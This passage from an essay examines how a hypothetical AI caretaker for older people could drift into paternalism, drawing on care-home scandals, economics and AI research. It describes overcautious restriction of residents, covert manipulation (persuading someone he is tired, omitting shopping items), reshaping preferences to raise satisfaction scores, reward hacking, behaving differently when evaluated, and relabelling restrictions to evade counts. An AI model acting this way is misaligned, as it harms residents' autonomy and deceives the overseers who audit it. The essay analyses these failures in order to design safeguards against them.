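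The aim can even lead back to overprotection. A broken hip removes many options, so a caretaker that looked far enough ahead might forbid the stroke survivor in London from walking the fifteen steps to the toilet. It would restrict the resident now to preserve freedoms it might never let them use.

### Reported wellbeing and shaped preferences

Another possible aim is to ask people how satisfied they are and try to raise the score. Their answers could reveal boredom and loneliness that don't show up in accident records, so the caretaker would count more of the flourishing that people lose. But a satisfaction score is still a proxy, like the drug rates that American nursing homes learned to manipulate. A caretaker can raise it by changing the person instead of their life. In *The Humanoids*, when the hero's wife complains of boredom, the robots give her a drug that wipes her mind and leaves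 her happy.

A caretaker could have a similar effect without drugs, because people get used to restriction. Suppose w starts at 1 in the restriction model, and each year people report a fifth less of their lost flourishing than they did the year before. The caretaker never lies to them, and every year it asks everyone and adjusts the restriction to fit their answers. After ten years, w has fallen to 0.11, restriction has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, and the true cost is 8.2.

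The yearly fall is invented, but Wing's patients were less keen to leave the longer they had been in hospital. Machines that learn preferences have the same weakness. The standard assistance game treats a person's preferences as fixed. If the machine can change them, it can score well by making people easier to please.

Not every change of this kind is a loss, since teachers also change what their pupils enjoy. If people really are content, they now lose less than the model estimates. But asking them isn't enough to establish that, just as it wasn't for patients who wanted to stay in hospital. It helps to know what people wanted before the caretaker arrived. Empowerment is harder to distort by changing what people want, because an open door counts whether or not the person still wants to go out.

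### What chatbots already do

Chatbots can influence what people believe and choose, though they have no power to lock anyone in. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from a week in December 2025. Other Claude models classified the transcripts by whether the conversation could distort the user's beliefs, and whether the user handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions.

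Severe risks were rare. The most common was the risk of distorted beliefs, which was severe in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. In some conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages word for word and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users who sent such messages soon regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

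Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe risks than to other conversations. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because those users did not know they had been misled. If a caretaker AI were trained to earn good ratings, those ratings would not reveal that it had misled users.

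Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, the software that scores possible answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, then used the preference model to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers to each. This did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers, so training a chatbot to score well on this preference model would probably not have fixed the problem.

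The study cannot show how often people came to harm, because it covered single conversations and not what users did afterwards. The lead researchers worked for Anthropic and used its models as judges, although the models' ratings were usually close to human ones. Most users asked for the scripts and verdicts they got, so this is evidence of people willingly giving up decisions, which is milder than the control in institutions but may be harder to notice.

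Sturgeon and colleagues tested 25 models on six behaviours that they believe support human agency, using 500 simulated requests for each behaviour. Another AI model scored the answers out of 100.

| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Respecting an unusual value the user holds | 42.1 |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim in the user's message | 39.6 |
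| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life choice to the user | 39.2 |
| Encourage learning | Guiding a learner without giving the answer | 33.5 |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or adviser | 33.0 |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for the missing facts that matter most | 24.2 |

The test of value manipulation comes closest to paternalism. A simulated user might care more about palindromes than money, and the model loses points for steering them toward money. Anthropic's models scored highest overall across the six behaviours but lowest on this one, at 25.1, compared with 56.2 for Meta's. Yet they did best at leaving major decisions to the user, scoring 59.5 against 17.8 for xAI's. Apparently, they left decisions to users more readily than they accepted unusual reasons for those decisions.

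These scores depend on what counts as support for agency. In the test of important decisions, the user asks the model to choose, sometimes because of stress. Refusing may protect the user's independence or override their wishes. People who rated a sample of the answers often disagreed with one another, and Sturgeon and colleagues advise against using the results to rank models.

The newest models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, are now out of date. Scores can also change quickly. Claude 3.5 models scored about 90 on social boundaries, but Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7.

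### What developers promise

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, asks Claude to care about users' wellbeing while respecting their autonomy. It calls paternalism and moralising disrespectful. If a legal activity would endanger only the user, Claude should generally favour the user's right to choose. The constitution accepts reliance on Claude if the user would endorse it on reflection. That test is sensible for someone who wants working code without learning to program, but less reliable for someone whose reflections Claude has influenced for years. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, tells its models not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance.

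In July 2026, Green, Macaskill and Steffeney warned in *AI companies are adopting ‘care language’* of "care-washing", in which companies use the language of care to make self-serving conduct look ethical. Companies gain when people use their products more and share more data, but the caring response may be to tell someone to log off. Their argument is about incentives and does not show that any particular company is insincere.

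A fair test would be to see what a company does when caring for users costs it money. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing an unflattering study of its own product. But the study doesn't show that the company gave up any revenue to fix the problems it found.

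## What the cases share and where AI differs

Evidence from institutions and narrower AI systems can help predict how a general-purpose AI caretaker would behave, but only if the causes of drift in those cases would also affect software.

### Six mechanisms in eight cases

In the table, "Yes" means there is good evidence of the mechanism, and "Partly" means a weaker or different version of it. "Unproven" means the mechanism is plausible but nobody has shown it, and "No" means it was absent. The table leaves out the reform experiments because they tried to undo these mechanisms, and general-purpose caretaker AI because there is nothing to observe yet.

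| Case | Harm is visible, lost flourishing is not | Emergency measure becomes routine | Complaint treated as symptom or error | Residents cannot leave | Measure replaces the aim | Outsiders see little |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St Elizabeths | Unproven | Unproven | Yes | Partly | Unproven | Partly |
| Pindown homes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Winterbourne View | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unproven | Partly |
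| American nursing homes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Arkansas | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Robodebt | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Oxevision | Yes | Partly | Unproven | Yes | Unproven | Partly |
| AI monitoring and companions for older people | Partly | Unproven | Unproven | Partly | Unproven | Unproven |

Difficulty leaving is the only mechanism that appears at least partly in every row. It applies even to Robodebt, which pursued people for debts after they had stopped claiming benefits. But its presence in every row follows almost directly from the definition of custodial care. Many decent homes also have residents who can't leave, so difficulty leaving can't explain drift by itself.

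Some of the other ratings are debatable. Robodebt gets a "Yes" for complaints because the system treated truthful reports of income as mistakes. Winterbourne View gets a "No" for visible harm because the agencies around it failed to recognise even the injuries as abuse. Outsiders there saw a good deal, but each saw only part of it. Most of the eight cases became well known because something had gone wrong, so the table can't show how often a home with the same features turns out well.

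The motives varied more than the mechanisms did. The abuse at Winterbourne View depended on people who were willing to hurt patients. In Arkansas and Australia, officials wanted consistency or money and never had to meet the people they harmed. Belts, bedroom cameras and fall sensors came mostly from a sincere wish to prevent injuries, and pindown combined a cheap solution with punishment that staff called therapy. Cruelty is probably the least likely of these motives to carry over to AI. The wish to save money carries over easily, because somebody has to buy the system, and its designers would deliberately build in the aim of protecting people.

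### What needs a human carer

*Institutions of care, moral proximity and demoralisation* (Hillman, 2015) describes 250 hours of observation in a British emergency department. A triage nurse facing a crowd of complaining patients said of the job that "you end up hating the patients". Hillman argues that staff in this position distance themselves from patients because it is distressing to feel responsible for people they can't help properly. This is not custodial care, since patients can walk out of an emergency department, but the nurse's remark could have appeared in the pindown log books.

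Software has no such distress to escape. But Hillman also noticed that staff attended to the computer system that tracked patients instead of to the patients, which can happen without any hatred.

The same distinction applies throughout the table. Staff close ranks against outsiders only when they are loyal to one another and have something to fear. An emergency measure at Hartshill Road became routine partly because new workers replaced those who had started it, but a default setting that nobody revisits could have the same effect in software. A low estimate of a resident's reliability is enough for a system to discount their complaint. A metric can also replace the aim it was meant to track without any ill will.

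### How an AI caretaker would differ

- It does not tire, fear patients, resent low pay or protect colleagues. The people who sell and run it still might.
- It can treat each person individually. Software could easily remember whose shirt is whose, for example, though Arkansas used its software to put everyone into 23 groups.
- It can record every decision, whereas nearly half of the pindown programmes were unsigned. Someone still has to read the record.
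- One policy can reach millions of people. Pindown spread to four homes out of nineteen in six years, while an update to a caretaker AI could reach every home that uses it overnight.
- Its errors can repeat together. A single wrong version of the Arkansas software disadvantaged about 19% of recipients.
- There may be no colleague to report abuse. Terry Bryan's email about Winterbourne View got nowhere, but at least somebody on the ward had written one.
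- A capable system can find restrictions that nobody thought to forbid. If it may not lock a man's door, it could book his taxi too late or persuade him that he is tired.

The first three differences are advantages, and the first removes much of what went wrong in Staffordshire. The last four mostly affect how far a mistake spreads and how long it lasts.

### Would a second system notice?

Using different AI systems in different homes, or having one system check another, may not prevent shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more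 accurate models from different companies, so better models may not bring more variety.

Kim and colleagues also used models to judge other models' answers. A judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. An AI inspector could therefore approve the very restrictions it would have imposed itself.

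Shared judgements among AI systems can also make it harder to escape a decision by leaving. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, up to twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If twenty firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% had none. Some of those applicants presumably suited the job badly, so not all of the gap is error. A resident who moved because one home's AI system would not let her walk alone might face the same restriction at the next.

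*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. But *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that the interpretation of such figures depends on how we would expect independent models to perform. Some questions are hard for everyone, and three careful forecasters can all be surprised by the same election. There is good evidence that models share many errors, but weaker evidence about how many of those errors come from how the models were built.

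Human staff also share errors, since most have absorbed the same ideas about safety. But they vary, so a resident can wait for an aide who will say yes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier work by Kleinberg and Raghavan showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

### The part of drift that needs no human weakness

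*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why rewarding good work can make the work worse when a job has several aims and the employer can measure only some of them. In its best-known example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may give up encouraging curiosity, which the tests don't measure.

In their mathematical example, a builder is happy to work a certain number of hours without extra pay. He can spend them on things the customer can measure, such as finishing on time, or on things the customer can't, such as care over details. His pay is ax + b, where x is his measured performance, a sets the size of the bonus, and b is a fixed fee.

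1. If a is zero, he earns the same however he divides his hours, so he is willing to do as the customer asks and give some time to each.
2. If a is above zero, every hour he moves to the measured task earns him more and costs him nothing. He therefore moves them all.
3. If the job is worthless without any care over details, the customer does best to offer no bonus at all.

Suppose a care home pays its night aide a bonus for fewer falls. Sitting with a resident who can't sleep earns the aide nothing, so in this model nobody gets any company. This happens even though the aide isn't tired or frightened and may like the residents very much. The result requires only two aims that compete for a limited resource, a reward that counts one of them, and a carer who responds to the reward. Developers train AI systems to respond to rewards, so the last condition is easier to meet with software than with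 people.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that employers should restrict other activities most tightly when the main work is hard to measure. They were writing about employees' private business on company time, but their finding may help explain why care organisations have so many rules, since a manager who can't tell whether staff are being kind can still forbid them to leave the ward.

Field evidence supports the main prediction. In an experiment with 126 Chinese factory workers, *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues) found that a bonus for quantity led workers to sacrifice quality. *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu 2012) studied American nursing homes after the government began publishing some of their quality scores. The published scores improved and the unpublished ones got worse. There was no evidence that homes had cut the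 staff or other resources behind the unpublished scores, so they seem to have shifted effort toward what was published.

Measurement can reduce control when it tracks the restrictions themselves. Earlier studies cited in *Health Care Providers and the Public Reporting of Nursing Home Quality* found that nursing homes' figures for physical restraint and antipsychotic use improved after public reporting. Some of that improvement may reflect inaccurate reporting rather than changes in care. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* cites research showing that nursing homes substantially underreported at least some problems.

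### From a builder to an AI system

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the same theory to AI. They assume a system's behaviour depends partly on the score it receives and partly on what its designers want. The weight on the score is λ, which they call the alignment gap. An aim that matters but earns no score keeps only 1 − λ of its proper weight.

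Suppose safety and flourishing matter equally, only safety is scored, and the benefit from each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, so returns diminish. With λ at 0, the system divides its effort equally. At 0.5, safety gets 80% of the effort, and at 0.9 it gets 99%. The numbers are invented, but they show that a system can give flourishing some weight and still neglect it almost completely.

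Wang and Huang also explain why unforeseen restrictions become more likely as a system gains more tools. Each tool can go wrong on its own, and so can each combination of two. Three tools form three pairs, which makes six things to check, while ten tools form 45 pairs, which makes 55. A regulator who tested each tool separately would cover half of the possible problems in the first system and 18% in the second. This assumes that every pair of tools matters, which is probably too pessimistic for a pair such as a lamp and a pill dispenser.

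*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a system that keeps improving its score indefinitely. If the system settles on a final state, anything people value that is missing from its goal ends up at the lowest possible level. In the paper's example of a video feed, users first gain and then lose as the system pursues the score further. Pursuing a score could therefore make a caretaker AI do well in a six-month pilot and badly later.

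### Does the comparison mislead?

A sceptic can use the economists' own theory to challenge the analogy. Employees have private interests, which is why employers have to pay them, but developers can choose an AI system's goals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, acknowledge that this difference seems critical. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model the difficulty disappears if worker and employer want the same thing, and in Wang and Huang's it disappears if λ is zero. Wang and Huang assume that a gap exists and prove only what follows from it.

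The sceptic can add that human carers neglect conversation because they run out of time. An aide with 60 alerts in a night has to choose, whereas software could answer all of them and talk to everyone who is awake, so safety work may no longer crowd out conversation. The theory may also be a poor guide to very capable systems. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* reports that the literature's conclusions often depend on small changes in the assumptions, and that an extensive search found only two papers in which the employer was less rational than the worker.

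AI can have more time than the staff of an understaffed ward, so it should do better at anything that needs only patience. But safety and flourishing compete within the resident's own life as well as for the carer's time. A man who walks to the toilet alone risks falling, however many hours his carer has. The restriction model doesn't depend on a shortage of staff, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result depends on limits in the world, which can remain when the carer's time is unlimited.

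Having no private interests isn't enough either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that an AI system pursues the goal its designers state, which may differ from the one they intend. The Arkansas software had no private interests, yet people lost their care because of a flowchart and the hours officials had attached to it. There is also some evidence of a gap between stated and intended goals in today's chatbots, since users gave above-average ratings to conversations that seemed to have misled them.

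People usually fill such gaps with common sense. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example, a worker paid to carry boxes walks around a vase even though the contract doesn't mention it, while a robot rewarded only for carrying boxes knocks it over. Current language models have learned a great deal about what people expect, and most would presumably avoid the vase. This is a serious point in the sceptic's favour, because it suggests that λ may be much smaller for these models than for older systems.

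But the staff in the London care homes had human common sense and still fetched the wheelchair. In elder care, workplace common sense is often that safety comes first. An AI system that learned its norms from care plans, incident reports and liability advice could fill every gap in its instructions as an anxious manager would.

Wang and Huang propose estimating λ by comparing how a system behaves when it is being evaluated and when it isn't. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* found such a difference in American nursing homes, which responded strongly to a government inspection in several core areas, but nearly all of the response disappeared as soon as the inspection ended. Researchers could run the same comparison on a caretaker AI by counting falls in some homes but not in others, and recording how often it encourages residents to walk in both groups.

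## Safeguards from custodial care applied to AI

The safeguards most worth copying for AI are those that limit a carer whatever its motives. Measures that raise morale, such as better pay and training, might have helped the staff at Hartshill Road, but they don't apply to software. Courts, regulators and volunteers have tried at least six such limits in custodial care, with mixed results.

### Permission that runs out

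English law on deprivation of liberty was strongly influenced by the case of HL, an autistic man who could not speak. In 1997 Bournewood Hospital in Surrey kept him for months and stopped his carers from visiting. At first the hospital did not formally detain him, because he had not tried to leave. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of his right to liberty.

Parliament then created the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, which began in 2009. A care home or hospital that wants to confine someone who lacks the capacity to agree must apply to the local council. The council sends assessors to check, among other things, whether confinement is in the person's best interests. Permission lasts up to a year. In an emergency, a home can authorise the confinement itself for seven days and extend that by another seven, according to the Care Quality Commission's *The state of health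 care and adult social care in England 2023/24*.

Councils could not keep up with applications. They received 364,900 in the year to March 2025, up from 195,840 in 2015–16, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, England, 2024 to 2025*. They completed only 21.1% of standard applications within the 21-day limit. Completed applications took 126 days on average. A home's emergency powers run out after 14 days, so a resident whose case took the average time could spend 16 weeks confined without lawful authority. Healthcare Inspectorate Wales' *Annual Report Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards (DoLS) Wales 2024-2025* describes similar delays. But the Care Quality Commission found one English council with no backlog.

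Councils refused only 2.5% of the applications they fully assessed. This may be because homes rarely ask for confinement they can't justify, or because assessors rarely say no. The figure also doesn't show how often an assessor agreed but made the home ease a restriction. Councils closed another 178,140 applications without any assessment, many presumably because the person had died or moved.

Much of the demand came from Cheshire West, a 2014 UK Supreme Court ruling. It held that people who lacked capacity counted as deprived of liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave, even if they seemed content. In June, the court overruled it in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026). Courts and assessors must now weigh many factors, including the purpose of the restrictions, how normal the setting is and whether the person objects.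 People without legal capacity can also give "valid consent" by showing that they are happy with their living arrangements, if they have a basic awareness of them. Nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt.

The ruling affects about 400,000 people in England and Wales, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Three members of chambers appear in a landmark Supreme Court decision* (2026). The association of council social care directors hopes to concentrate on those most in need, which is reasonable given the backlog. Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society said the decision set disabled people back decades. The parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights' letter, *Supreme Court judgment on the meaning of “deprivation of liberty”* (2026), asked ministers how they would prevent rushed findings of consent. This matters because the hospital in HL's case had treated his failure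 to resist as agreement.

In its guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), the government warns staff that compliance is not automatically consent and asks them to consider whether sedation, fear or a wish not to be a burden is keeping someone quiet. When residents do object, their objections can still carry weight. One resident's complaints about a curfew helped to show a deprivation of liberty in a case described in Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection's *P’s objections to early evening curfew are “compelling” evidence* (2026). But the same group's *After AGNI, are local authorities attempting to conclude proceedings inappropriately?* (2026) reports that another resident's lawyer argued the Supreme Court judgment had led councils to try to end court cases inappropriately.

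A test that depends on contentment is risky for caretaker AI because, if the AI has changed what a resident wants, its operator could cite the resulting contentment as consent. The judges did recognise that electronic monitoring can be overused or abused even in someone's own home, in a passage quoted in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*.

Every restriction an AI system imposes should have its own record of the harm it prevents, the milder measures that failed and the date it ends. The system's reading of a resident's mood should not count as consent. On the end date, the software should lift the restriction unless someone outside the company has renewed it. An auditor could check this by testing the doors, appliances and settings covered by a hundred expired restrictions. English law does not lift restrictions automatically, so a care home's door can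 stay locked after its permission expires.

### Visitors without appointments

A United Nations protocol on preventing torture, in force since 2006, requires participating countries to have independent bodies that visit places where people are deprived of liberty. The visitors choose where to go, read the records and speak to residents in private. Their remit can include psychiatric hospitals and locked care homes as well as prisons.

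Richard Carver and Lisa Handley compared 16 countries over three decades in *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016). They found that monitoring helped prevent torture, but less than good practice in the first hours of detention, such as telling the family and calling a lawyer. Their evidence came mainly from police stations and prisons, so it is only a rough guide to care homes. Monitors also need to be let in. In 2022, UN inspectors suspended a visit to Australia after New South Wales kept them out of its facilities and Queensland kept them out of mental health wards.

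In the Australian state of Victoria, volunteers known as community visitors arrive unannounced at disability homes and psychiatric units, and report to parliament each year. They can get to know residents in a way few inspectors do, but they can't order a home to change. Ombudsmen mostly hear from people who are able to complain. Eichler (2026), in *Adult social care complaints up 22%*, reports that complaints in England rose sharply over one year. This may be because care got worse or because people became more willing to complain.

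Inspectors of a caretaker AI should be able to connect to the live system without warning, pose as a resident and read its records of restrictions on residents. They should also compare its behaviour in official tests with its behaviour on ordinary days, and a regulator could set the largest acceptable difference in advance. Someone still needs to visit in person, since logs won't show, for example, that a woman has stopped cooking because the AI's voice in her kitchen makes her nervous. In a private home, the resident should decide whether to let the visitor in.

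### Somebody on the resident's side

Steven Neary, a young autistic man from west London, went to a council unit for a short stay around New Year 2010. The council kept him there for almost a year, although he and his father wanted him home. The council itself repeatedly authorised the confinement, and it did not appoint an independent advocate until the autumn. The advocate supported his return. In 2011 a judge ruled that the council had acted unlawfully.

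An advocate who agrees with the carers may be little use to a resident who objects. An 88-year-old woman with dementia, known in court as AJ, strongly opposed living in a care home, but the relative appointed to represent her had supported the move and did not challenge it. The judge in her case held in 2015 that councils should not appoint a representative who is unlikely to take a resident's objection to court.

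Advocates may matter more after the 2026 ruling, because outside assessors will check fewer people's care arrangements. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026) describes the case of twin sisters whose restrictions no longer counted as a deprivation of liberty. Their barrister argued that a council that imposes restrictions should not be the only judge of whether they remain proportionate. The judge rejected a general requirement for someone independent of the state. He relied instead on existing duties to review care and provide advocates, which protect people only if councils carry them out.

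Hybrid Horizons' *The Care Floor* proposes judging automated services partly by whether a person can reach a human and whether that human can change the outcome. Both are easy to test by phoning the service and timing the response. For a caretaker AI, an objection should reach an advocate within one working day, and neither the company nor whoever pays for the system should choose that advocate. The company should publish how many objections reached an advocate on time and how many led to a change. A second chatbot would be a poor substitute for a human advocate because AI models often make the same mistakes.

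### A way to leave

Years before its algorithm cut people's care hours, Arkansas ran a randomised trial in which some care recipients got a monthly allowance to hire their own aides, including relatives. Those recipients were more satisfied and had fewer unmet needs than people who relied on agencies, and their health was no worse. Agencies were short of workers, so some of the benefit came from getting any help at all.

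An English trial of individual care budgets, published in 2008, also found that people felt more in control. But older people with a budget reported lower psychological wellbeing, perhaps because they found arranging their own care a burden. A right to leave therefore needs to come with practical help.

A resident should be able to switch off a caretaker AI or change supplier within seven days, without losing care hours or paying a penalty. A human service should be one of the choices. Regulators could test this by timing how long it takes a few hundred volunteers, including people with dementia who have a representative to help, to leave their supplier. They should also check which AI model each supplier uses, because a new supplier that uses the same model may make the same decisions.

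### Counting restrictions in public

Olaseni Lewis, aged 23, died in 2010 after police officers restrained him in a London psychiatric hospital. A 2018 law that bears his name requires mental health units in England to record their use of force and the government to publish figures. Australia publishes seclusion rates for its public psychiatric wards, which roughly halved in the decade after 2009. Hospitals were also running programmes to reduce seclusion at the time, so the fall can't be attributed to publication alone.

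Ireland has gone further on cameras. Under a Mental Health Commission code and guidance from the Data Protection Commission, residential care services there will have to declare where they use CCTV and why, and review the technology they already use (Michael, 2026, *Residential care services will have to declare where CCTV is being used*). The review may be the most useful part, because devices can stay in place long after anyone remembers why they were installed. Each service still writes its own justification for using CCTV, so someone independent needs to read it. Consent is a separate problem, as it was on the English psychiatric wards.

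Software can easily count its own restrictions, so a supplier should publish their number and length per 1,000 resident-days for each home and each version of the software. The count should include requests the software refuses and repeated attempts to talk someone out of a plan. Otherwise a company could lower its count by relabelling a restriction as a "recommendation", much as some American nursing homes relabelled residents as having schizophrenia.

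### Asking residents and watching what they do

Australia pays an outside organisation to interview a sample of residents in each nursing home every year, and the answers count toward the home's star rating. Residents may speak more freely to a stranger than to the person who will help them shower tomorrow. But interviews can miss people who no longer speak, so someone also has to watch what residents do.

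Observing residents closely takes time. A British trial in 50 care homes tested Dementia Care Mapping, a method of closely observing residents and improving their care, with the homes' own staff as observers. It did not reduce agitation, and only about a quarter of the homes assigned to the programme got beyond the first round. The method may not work well, or busy staff may not be the right people to carry it out.

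An AI supplier should pay into a fund for outside researchers who assess how residents live before the system arrives and at least once a year afterwards. They could count outings, visits and meals cooked, and ask residents what they would like to do but can't. The supplier's voice assistant should not conduct these interviews. If falls decrease while outings drop by half, the system should lose its approval until someone can explain why.

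### Australia's statement of rights

Australia has tried to combine several of these safeguards in one law. A Royal Commission reported in 2021 that at least one in three people in aged care had experienced substandard care. It made 148 recommendations, including a new law based on older people's rights rather than providers' funding.

The new Aged Care Act took effect on 1 November 2025. Its statement of rights covers privacy, independent advocates and freedom to complain without reprisal. It also includes the right to take personal risks in pursuit of a better life, which puts the principle of dignity of risk into law. Providers must show that they understand these rights and have practices designed to respect them. Residents can complain to a commissioner, but nobody can enforce the statement directly in court.

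The early evidence is more about access to care than about daily life. In 2025, more than 80,000 people already approved for home care were waiting for it, and a right to choose a carer is of little use to someone who doesn't have one. The Royal Commission was still collecting evidence of poor care after an earlier charter of rights took effect in 2019, so a list of rights is not enough. The new Act gives regulators more powers, but after one year it is too early to call it a success or a failure.

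An AI company that publishes principles about autonomy is like a care provider that hangs a charter on the wall. In both cases, the principles become useful when the people they are meant to protect can point to one and somebody has the power to act on it.

### A woman and her stove

The political theorist Joan Tronto argues that good family care rests on things that families rarely have to spell out but institutions must discuss openly and settle: what the care is for, who has power over whom, and how the care will fit each person's particular needs. She expects conflict over these questions and wants institutions to have a place to resolve it.

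Her questions can be used to check the design of a home-care AI. Suppose Margaret, who is 79 and has mild dementia, lives alone in a flat with a gas stove. Twice this month she has left a burner on and gone to watch television. The AI proposes to stop her using the stove.

If a woman in its care keeps leaving the stove on, a caretaker AI should first try spoken reminders and a timer that turns off an unattended burner. Meanwhile, a person should check whether a new medicine, an infection or failing eyesight is the cause, and ask whether an electric stove with an automatic cut-off would solve the problem. The AI should never get around these steps by leaving ingredients off her shopping list or persuading her that she is too tired to cook.

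The limits below are illustrative, and the fire service should help set the real ones.

| Step | When the AI may use it | Whom it tells | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | A burner is on and she has left the kitchen for five minutes | Margaret | When she answers |
| Shut-off | She doesn't answer within two minutes, or a sensor detects smoke or gas | Margaret, and the emergency services if there is smoke or gas | When she turns the burner back on, once the air is clear |
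| Temporary block | There has been a fire, or three shut-offs in a week despite the reminders | Margaret at once; her chosen contact, care coordinator and advocate within an hour | After 72 hours |
| Longer limit | An independent occupational therapist has watched her cook and agrees | The same people, with the reasons in writing | After 28 days, unless a new visit supports renewal |

Margaret can contest any step by saying no, pressing a button or telling a visitor. Repeatedly trying to turn on a blocked stove also counts as an objection, since she may not remember the formal procedure. The AI then passes her case to the advocate without arguing with her. A reviewer from outside the company and the care agency decides within three days and can lift the block. If nobody reviews the case in time, the block ends and the automatic shut-off stays active.

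The reviewer should examine the purpose of the limit on Margaret's cooking by asking whether it prevents fires or mainly satisfies the landlord's insurer. If an electric stove would remove most of the danger, it would be hard to defend still banning her from cooking. The reviewer should also consider power, because her daughter may pay for the system and want the stove off permanently. The daughter should be able to give evidence, but not to set the limit from her phone. The limit should also take account of Margaret's particular needs. She makes soup for a neighbour every Friday, and it simmers for two hours. A rule about unattended burners would treat that as a danger every week unless somebody adjusted it for her.

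Researchers could check the result by counting the meals Margaret cooks each week before and after the AI arrives. If she goes from seven to none without any formal block, the system has probably restricted her in a way it did not record.

### Paperwork and delay

Safeguards can easily turn into paperwork. Pindown produced hundreds of written programmes, and Winterbourne View's policies were impressive on paper. AI makes this worse because it can write a fluent, individual justification for every restriction in seconds. A nurse's careful two-page explanation is some evidence that the nurse thought about the patient, but the same document from software is very little evidence of similar thought.

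Reviewers should therefore spend their time with residents and read fewer documents. This is practical only if blocks are rare. Suppose 10,000 people have the same system as Margaret, and each faces one temporary block a year. A reviewer who makes two visits a day on 220 working days could handle 440 cases, so the scheme would need about 23 reviewers, or about 270 if the software blocked each stove once a month. A regulator could limit the number of blocks to what its reviewers can handle. The English safeguards had no such limit, and the backlog grew.

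The other objection is that people could die in a fire while the AI waits for an advocate, including neighbours in a block of flats who never agreed to Margaret's risk. The AI may therefore turn off a burner immediately and explain afterwards. Suppose it acts on 1,000 unattended burners, of which ten would have started a fire. Turning them off briefly would delay a meal for the other 990 people. Blocking every stove for 28 days would deprive those 990 people of more than 27,000 days of cooking in total.

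Even so, someone will eventually win an appeal and then have a serious fire. The reviewer will get the blame, and the next reviewer will be more cautious. Regulators could reduce that pressure by investigating a sample of lost appeals as thoroughly as they investigate fires, including cases where people stopped eating properly or moved into a care home because they could no longer cook.
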